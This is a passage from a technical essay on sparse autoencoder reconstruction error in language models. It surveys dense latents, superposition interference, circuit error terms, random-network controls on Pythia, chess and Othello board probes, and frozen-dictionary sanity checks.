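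So the earlier estimate that only about 3% of the variance is dense could be far too low, and dense activity could account for most of the error floor. But real activations are not spread evenly. Pure noise also cannot be the whole explanation, because when Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on the nonlinear error, its latents were almost as interpretable as those of an SAE trained on the linear error.

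### Interference from computing in superposition

Overlap between feature directions can cause SAE error when a layer computes new features from the overlapping ones, though overlap alone does not. The layer reads each overlapping feature slightly inaccurately, and it can pass these mistakes on as small nonzero values for features that should be zero.

Small errors add up because there are so many features. Suppose a layer can write a million features and 100 of them are active with strength 1. If every feature is also off by an independent random amount of about 0.005, the errors have a total squared length of 1,000,000 × 0.005² = 25, compared with 100 for the active features. The errors would then make up a fifth of the activation's squared length. They would look like Gaussian noise, and no sparse code could reconstruct them, even though superposition produced them.

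Without some correction, the interference would be far worse. If 100 features are active in 4,096 dimensions, each reading has noise of about 0.16. A layer that passed on a million such readings unchanged would produce noise whose squared length is more than 200 times that of the signal. In *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) therefore expect networks that compute in superposition to suppress small errors. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) traces the idea to theoretical work by Hänni and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also distinguish storing features from computing them, because for some families of logical tasks a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

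Heimersheim and Mendel tested the prediction on an early layer of GPT-2 small. They rotated real activations in random directions and found that the model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau for artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A commenter on their report objected that the result does not require superposition, since any network that works well on familiar inputs might behave this way. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seems necessary to explain the results, though not necessarily the one in that theory.

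The plateau gives a rough test of whether SAE error is random noise. An error that is perpendicular to the reconstruction and accounts for a fifth of the activation's squared length corresponds to a rotation of about 27 degrees. If the error were random, replacing the activation with its reconstruction should barely affect a model with a 40-degree plateau. The test is rough because the plateau's width may differ between layers and models, and SAE tests usually replace the activations at every token instead of only one.

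*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents do not have plateaus like those around real activations. These combinations therefore lack something in real activations that matters to later layers. It could be part of the SAE error or the way real features occur together.

### Dense signals that the network uses

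The clearest evidence of useful dense activity comes from latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Sun and colleagues showed that these latents reflect the network rather than SAE training, and also looked for their functions in Gemma 2 2B. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. The model always needs this information, for example to predict when a sentence will end, so there is no reason for it to be sparse.

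Other dense latents adjust how confident the model is. At layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents read from directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, so someone who checked only that effect might dismiss them as noise. But removing one such latent's direction changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing a typical latent's direction did. This change shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations, which suggests that the model uses the direction to control its confidence through the rescaling. Another 20% of the dense latents at that layer raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

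Another group of dense latents appears to have no fixed meaning. In one passage, a pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of such a pair, the generated text often moved towards the topic that latent had marked in the passage. The effect was usually unclear when judged against topics from other passages. If these latents represent whatever topic is current, they conflict with two parts of the full claim, because they are neither sparse nor monosemantic. However, the researchers could not rule out that each latent has a general meaning that is hard to describe.

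Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues interpret each pair as the SAE's way of representing a single line, since a latent cannot take negative values. Gao and colleagues had seen similar pairs in GPT-2 and suspected failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling false activity in the other. Sun and colleagues' removal experiment supports their own interpretation, at least for Gemma. But they explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

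All of this activity is in the reconstruction, so it shows that dense signals exist but not that they cause the error. The theorem of Ma and colleagues suggests that an SAE keeps dense signals that are strong and occupy a few directions, and loses those that are weak or spread out. If Gemma has dense signals that are strong and occupy a few directions, it may well have others that its SAEs miss.

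### Does removing the error harm the network?

Models usually perform worse when SAE reconstructions replace their activations. When Gao and colleagues inserted their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on another common scale, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

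The effect also appears outside language models. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) reports the accuracy of a system that finds defects in images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the SAE error lowered the average score across 40 categories from 0.872 to 0.837, a loss of about a tenth of the system's advantage over chance.

Some error seems to be harmful or useless. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions gave better predictions than the original activations. Adding back the part of the error that was locally perpendicular to the prediction raised the loss by 0.33. This shows that an SAE can improve a model's predictions by discarding part of an activation. But this SAE relies on a subspace chosen for its relevance to predictions, so the result may not apply to ordinary SAEs.

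Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2 small's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same size, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the difference, and Gurnee concluded that the errors were systematic rather than random.

The comparison was less fair than it seemed because a random change spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, while real activations vary mostly in some of them. If only 100 of the dimensions mattered to later layers, a random change would have about 13% of its squared length in those dimensions, and a change of the same size confined to them would do much more damage. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes that pointed towards another real activation than to random ones, though Heimersheim later became less confident in this result. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*,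 Lee and Heimersheim (2024) then tested SAE errors against an improved baseline and found that the errors' effect was no longer unusually high.

This answers Gurnee's claim that the errors are abnormally harmful, but they still do damage. If SAE error does about as much damage as a change towards another real activation, which is the baseline Engels and colleagues describe, then it lies largely in directions that the network uses. That is evidence against the error being noise with no effect, but it doesn't distinguish between missing features, mistakes in the strengths of learned features, and useful dense signals, which would all lie in such directions.

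### Error terms in circuits

Samuel Marks and colleagues developed sparse feature circuits, a method that traces a model's behaviour through SAE latents and keeps the error at each layer as a separate term, so that researchers can measure its effect on a particular task. In one task, the model must choose the right verb form after a phrase like "The girls that the assistants hate". Deleting the error terms for the activations that carry information from layer to layer damaged performance much more than deleting the error terms for the outputs of individual components.

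Other researchers later re-examined this circuit in Gemma 2 2B. They scored how much of the model's performance survived, with 1 for the full model and 0 for a model with every part of the circuit set to its average. Setting the error terms at the last word to their averages in all but the final two layers reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important latents at each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to about 0.8. They suggested that the error in earlier layers contains intermediate steps in computing features that SAEs detect only later.

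A commenter proposed a simpler explanation. Without its error, a reconstruction may be so unlike a normal activation that later layers fail to process it, even if the error contains no information about the task. The researchers replied that inserting the error terms from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject pushed the model towards the singular verb form, and vice versa. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection.

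The swap shows that the error contains information about the subject, but not that this information is dense. If an SAE has a latent for plural subjects and underestimates the latent's strength by 10%, the missing 10% is in the error and varies with the sentence. Swapping the error would then change the verb even though the network stored the feature sparsely. To learn more, the researchers would have to swap the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, as the commenter suggested.

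Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced paths of influence from the input tokens to the prediction in an 18-layer model. They used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a component's output from its input. Weighted by strength, 39% of the influence ran through error terms. The error at each layer can be much smaller than that, because a path can pass through many steps and the error accumulates. If 5% of the influence were lost to error at each of ten steps, about 40% of the total would be left unexplained.

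### Variance and causal importance

An FVU measures only the size of the error, but within one series of SAEs for the same layer, size is a good guide to how much the error harms the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues varied the width and kept the number of active latents fixed, the damage to predictions followed a smooth power law in the squared error. This agrees with the finding that the linear and nonlinear errors both raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

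The relation does not hold across layers and token positions. In GPT-2 small, the first token of a text has a very long activation in most layers, and SAEs reconstruct it with an unusually small relative error. Yet in those layers, replacing this activation with its reconstruction harms predictions more than doing the same for other tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that the long activation is mainly used by later tokens, which attend to it.

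*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found almost no relation between an SAE's FVU and how well the separate effects of its latents predict their combined effect on behaviours such as copying and subject-verb agreement. It compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, and the correlations between FVU and two measures of prediction failure ranged from −0.11 to 0.03 across three behaviours. Because it tested the latents and not the error itself, the result shows only that a better reconstruction does not necessarily give a better account of behaviour.

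In Anthropic's 2026 report on a global workspace in language models, a component with only 6 to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector carried most of the effect that the researchers tested. An SAE that missed only this component would still explain more than 93% of the vector's variance but would lose most of that effect.

An error floor of 0.2 therefore puts no limit on how much of the network's computation depends on the missing part, and neither does the estimate that 3% of the variance is dense. That 3% could be negligible, or it could include signals that the model depends on for every token. The full claim makes an exception for "small noise", which should mean noise that can be removed with almost no change in the network's behaviour. In most of these experiments, the total SAE error is not small in this sense. We don't know whether the dense component is, because no current method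 reliably separates it from the SAE's own mistakes.

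## What do autoencoders trained on random networks show?

SAE error depends on the network, its input text and the SAE. To find out how much of the error comes from what the network has learned, researchers train a second SAE on a control network with random weights. The control still turns each token into an activation, but its weights contain nothing learned from data. If the two SAEs have similar errors, learned features may have little effect on the size of the error.

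### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models. Their models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and they trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- The ordinary trained model.
- A fully random model, with Gaussian random numbers in place of all the weights. The random numbers had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
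- A random model that kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- The model as it stood before the first step of training.
- A control with the trained weights but a fresh random embedding for every token, so that the same word looked different each time it occurred.

The SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and had 64 latents per activation dimension, or 262,144 latents for the largest model.

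The three random networks were much closer to the trained network than to the control in explained variance and in the angle between activation and reconstruction. SAEs often explained far less of the control's variance, and their error tended to grow from layer to layer on the control but shrink on the other four versions. Heap and colleagues plot these results without giving exact values, so it is hard to say how close the trained and random networks were.

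The control fed random embeddings to a trained network, while the random networks processed real text. SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations more accurately than the control's, so the structure of the input seems to affect SAE error more than whether the weights are trained. However, a trained network never encounters random embeddings in normal use, and its layers may process them abnormally.

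The two networks with rescaled random weights resembled the trained network more than the untrained original did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the size of the weights changes a lot during training. If so, part of any difference in error between a trained and an untrained network comes from the size of the weights rather than from features.

The SAEs may also have been undertrained. They were trained on 100 million tokens, while in Koriagin and colleagues' Llama experiments, an SAE half as wide as the largest of these was still improving after 640 million. Short training could make the errors look alike by adding a similar amount to each. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns with a billion tokens on the models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, but did not run this check on the largest model.

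### One latent per token

A random network can be easy to reconstruct because each token has a fixed input vector. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each activation at the input is one of about 50,000 vectors. An SAE with 262,144 latents can give every token its own latent and reconstruct each vector exactly with one active latent. This works equally well for random and learned embeddings, but it fails for the control, where a token has no fixed vector. Later layers mix in information from other tokens, which makes the method less exact, but they add to the token's original vector instead of replacing it.

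The latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks fit this account. One latent at layer 20 of the fully random 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the token "Stark" in the names of a town, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. A latent at layer 24 of the random model with trained embeddings responded to the word "tasks" in text about both cryptocurrency and cell biology.

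Such latents are easy to describe, so they do well on automated tests of interpretability. In the main test, a language model wrote a description of a latent from examples of text that activated it. It then received new examples with some tokens marked and predicted whether those tokens activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. For the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

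Heap and colleagues also tested a deliberately poor SAE, with only two latents per dimension and four active latents. It explained clearly less variance than their standard SAE, but its latents scored about as high on interpretability.

The entropy of a latent's activity across tokens measures how closely the latent is tied to one token. It is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. Entropy increased with depth in the trained network, but it was generally lower in the random networks and did not show the same increase.

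The paper's appendix shows two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. The six from layers 0 to 8 have an average entropy of 0.09 and an average interpretability score of 0.92, while the six from layers 20 to 28 average 0.53 and 0.75. Two latents from the control's first layer have similarly high entropies, about 0.56, but scores of 0.50. High entropy can therefore mean that a latent represents something more general than a word, or nothing at all. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. In random networks, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

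### Do random layers preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for their results. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may make their input look sparser than it was.

A short proof shows that multiplication by a matrix preserves superposition. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

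Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

This has the same form as before, with the same list z, so the same features are present at the same strengths. Only their directions have changed, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. For example, suppose W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. A feature of strength 3 along (1, 1) gives the activation (3, 3). W turns this into (6, 3), which is still a feature of strength 3, but along (2, 1).

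The same argument applies to any dense component of the input x. W passes it on too, so SAE error on a random network can come from the network's input.

The proof also does not imply that the FVU stays the same. Suppose two features lie along the two coordinate axes with strengths 2 and 1, and an SAE reconstructs only the first. It misses 20% of the squared length (1/5). If W doubles the first coordinate, the strengths become 4 and 1, and the SAE misses about 6% (1/17). If W doubles the second coordinate instead, the SAE misses half. All three activations have the same sparse code, so two networks can have different FVUs just because their weights stretch the space differently.

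Real layers also include nonlinearities. A ReLU layer without offsets preserves scaling, since doubling the input doubles the output, so a feature that occurs alone keeps a single direction. But the layer does not preserve addition. For example, ReLU maps (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1), but it maps the sum of the two inputs, (0, 0), to (0, 0). A random nonlinear layer could therefore turn a sparse sum into an output that is not a sparse sum.

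Heap and colleagues examined this case with simulations. In the simplest one, they projected three sparse features into a plane and passed the resulting points through a random network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Most points lay along a few lines both before and after passing through the network, as expected when one feature usually dominates. Fewer points lay between the lines afterwards, which suggested that the network might strengthen the sparse structure.

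They then made activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and a comparison set of Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. As expected, SAEs needed much less latent activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise. After both sets passed through a random network, the difference was much smaller. SAEs could code the network's output fairly sparsely even when its input was noise.

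This result weakens the case for treating good reconstruction as evidence of features, because the Gaussian input had none. One possible explanation is that random weights stretch some directions and shrink others. Multiplying Gaussian noise by one square random matrix halves its effective dimension, by a standard measure. An SAE with a limited number of active latents captures more of a signal that occupies fewer dimensions, even if the signal contains no sparse features. Heap and colleagues measured superposition only through this trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, so they could not distinguish sparse features from low effective dimension.

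Finally, Heap and colleagues repeated the test on word embeddings, including GloVe vectors. These were easier to code sparsely than Gaussian noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Passing them through a random network again made them easier to code. They found some support for both explanations and left open which is more important in language models.

### Measures that separate trained networks from random ones

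In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a random-network control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model. Heap and colleagues cite it as a case where automated interpretability scores separated trained from random networks. The original results are more mixed, since the random network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's on the test of predicting when a latent is active.

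The reason was again single-token latents. The random network had more of them, and they responded only to their token even when weakly active, which made their activations easy to predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher. The random network's remaining latents scored about as poorly as polysemantic neurons, and Bricken and colleagues could find no sensible interpretation for most of these latents.

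The trained network did better on two other tests: scoring by a person, and using a latent's description to predict which next tokens the latent made more likely. The median score on the second test was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, or chance, for the random one. That gap was inevitable, because random output weights give a latent arbitrary effects on the next token. The gap confirms that the trained network uses the directions, but it doesn't measure how sparse the activations are.

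Board games give a clearer test, because researchers know what the network has to work out. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small models that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello from lists of earlier moves. The lists do not show the board, so the models must infer where the pieces are. The researchers trained SAEs on the sixth layer of each model and of a version with random weights, and scored them in two ways:

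- Coverage takes each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the single latent that detects it best. The score is the average across all such facts.
- Board reconstruction first finds latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some fact. It then uses them to fill in the board in new games.

Both scores combine false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best result for each method.

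| Score | SAE on the random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The latents of the trained networks contain far more information about the board than those of the random networks, so SAEs pick up structure that comes from training. A latent for each token would not be enough to represent the board, because the position of a piece depends on the whole game. Some board facts are easier to guess. Shi and colleagues point out that a probe on a randomly initialised chess model scored 0.89 for castling rights, which are correlated with the move number. In the trained model's first layer, board reconstruction scored 0.52, but fell to 0.01 when the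 researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares.

Heap and colleagues argue that chess may not be a good guide to language. Useful concepts in language tend to be rare, so the sparse structure of text already corresponds to meaning. Useful concepts in chess need not be rare, and because a board can hold up to 32 pieces, facts about their positions are not very sparse.

The board scores do not measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activation, so a large gap in board scores is compatible with a small gap in SAE error. The scores do show that the SAE failed to give many facts about the board their own latents, even though the network represented those facts in a linearly readable form. Linear probes could read almost the whole board from the trained network, but single latents matched individual facts much less well.

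In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on a network component's input and another on its output, then measured how many input latents affected each output latent. These connections were always substantially sparser in trained language models than in ones with random weights, even for ordinary SAEs. Penalizing the connections during SAE training increased sparsity by a larger proportion in the trained models. Training a language model therefore clearly changes how latents in one place depend on latents in another, which reconstruction error at a single layer does not measure.

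### Random directions in the autoencoder

The frozen-SAE controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* use a trained network and put the randomness in the SAE instead. Korznikov and colleagues tried three versions. One froze the latents' directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's weights at theirs. The third, the soft-frozen version, let training move each direction only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

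At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 0.85 of the variance and the soft-frozen version explained 0.79. The soft-frozen SAEs also scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability and on a test of how well edits to latents change the model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

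The gap in reconstruction is larger than it looks from the two figures. The soft-frozen SAE has an FVU of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary one, which is 43% more error. Across the two Gemma layers and one Llama 3 8B layer tested, soft-frozen SAEs had 43% to 66% more error than ordinary ones. For comparison, on the curve fitted to Gemma 2 9B, making the dictionary 64 times narrower increases the error by about 40%. Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with frozen versions.

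A cosine of 0.8 also allows a latent's decoder direction to rotate by 37 degrees, after which 36% of its squared length comes from training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 37 degrees of any particular feature. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature's direction exactly. A decoder direction that starts perpendicular to the feature can rotate until its cosine with the feature is 0.6. The encoder isn't restricted in this way and can learn to detect the feature accurately, which may explain the good interpretability scores.

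Korznikov and colleagues varied the limit for a BatchTopK SAE at the same layer, and the results show how much a slight loosening helps.

| Lowest permitted cosine with the starting direction | Share of squared length training can choose | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (directions fixed) | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.22 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.15 |

Fixed random directions left more than half of the variance unexplained. Allowing the directions a tenth of the full freedom to change removed nearly half of that error, so the directions an SAE learns reflect something about the activations.

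In the same experiment, an ordinary SAE had already reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs reduce their error mainly by making small adjustments to nearly random directions, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

A large SAE error can come partly from limits on the dictionary. On the same activations, and at the same width and sparsity, the soft-frozen SAEs had an FVU of 0.18 to 0.30, while ordinary SAEs had an FVU of 0.11 to 0.20. The extra error came entirely from forcing the dictionary's directions to stay close to where they started. If ordinary training also keeps directions too close to their starting points, some of its error has the same cause. Frozen-SAE controls can't show how much, because nobody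 knows the error of the best possible dictionary.

### What follows for high and low error?

An SAE can reconstruct a random network's activations fairly well, so a low error is poor evidence that a trained network has learned sparse features. But if almost every network gives a low error, a high error could still be strong evidence that a network has not learned them.

Suppose an SAE has a 90% chance of achieving a low error if the trained network stores what it has learned as sparse sums, and a 75% chance if it does not, since even random networks often allow a low error. Starting from even odds, a low error raises the probability of sparse sums only from 50% to 55%. A high error has a 10% chance in the first case and 25% in the second, so it lowers the probability to 29%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a low error is weaker evidence here than a high one.

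Whether an SAE's error is high therefore depends on the random baseline. If SAEs have an FVU of 0.2 on both a trained network and a random version of it, which has no learned features, the error gives little reason to think that training produced something an SAE cannot represent, even though the ideal FVU is zero. An FVU well above the random baseline would be better evidence, but the extra error could still consist of rare learned features, which the full claim allows.

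The results on Pythia are closer to the first case. Similar errors would be more likely if most of the error came from the SAE's training, the input or the network's design than if it came from rare features or curved structures that the network had learned. But similar totals can have different causes. The SAE might miss variance from the mixing of tokens in a random network, and the same amount from features for obscure facts in a trained one.

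The single-token latents make this problem worse. Suppose token identity accounts for 70% of the variance in a random network and 40% in a trained one, and an SAE captures all of it in both. With an FVU of 0.2 in each, the SAE would miss two thirds of the remaining variance in the random network but only a third in the trained one. Equal errors would hide how much better the SAE does on the trained network beyond token identity.

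A random network with 50,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions already has far more directions than dimensions, and few of those directions are active at once. In a purely geometric sense, it stores token identities in superposition without having learned anything. An SAE that reconstructs the network's activations well may therefore be describing it correctly, but this cannot show that training leads networks to use superposition for the features they learn. Evidence for that has to involve features that random networks lack, such as the position of a knight on a chessboard.

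### Comparing error floors

The most useful comparison would be between error floors fitted to a trained network and to random versions of it, over the same range of dictionary widths. The fitted floors for GPT-4, Gemma and Llama all come from trained networks. Gao and colleagues' experiment with Gaussian vectors gives a comparison for pure noise, but the activations of a random network processing real text are far from pure noise.

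Heap and colleagues come closest to measuring an error floor. For Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, they varied the number of latents per dimension from 16 to 128, with 16 or 32 latents active. The results were stable, and the five versions of the model kept the same order. But they did not fit a floor, and an eightfold range of widths is too narrow to establish one, since even a 64-fold range can leave it in doubt.

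If the trained network had a clearly higher error floor than its random versions, training would have added something that SAEs cannot easily represent. Researchers could then look for it in the inputs where the two errors differ most. If the floors were about equal, the SAE or the text would more likely be the cause, and the floor would be weak evidence against the full claim. If the trained network had a lower floor, training would have made the activations easier to describe as sparse sums, which would be modest evidence for the hypothesis.

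The comparison would need random networks that match the trained one in the size of their weights and in how variance is spread across directions, because random weights can change the FVU by stretching the space. Researchers should also subtract each token's average activation before measuring the error, so that latents that each represent a single token don't obscure differences in the rest of the activation. They should train each SAE until its error levels off.

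A single random network would not be enough either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating random networks as a statistical baseline. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks, count how many score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

Here the score could be the fitted floor, and the test would check whether the trained network's floor is higher than those of random networks. With one random network, p cannot be lower than 0.5. To reach 0.05, the trained network's floor would have to exceed the floors of at least 19 random networks. Fitting each floor requires SAEs of several widths, so testing 20 networks at five widths would take 100 SAEs. That is feasible for a small model. For the largest Pythia model, Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of the network at a single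 width, so the same test would take roughly 7,000 hours if every width took as long.
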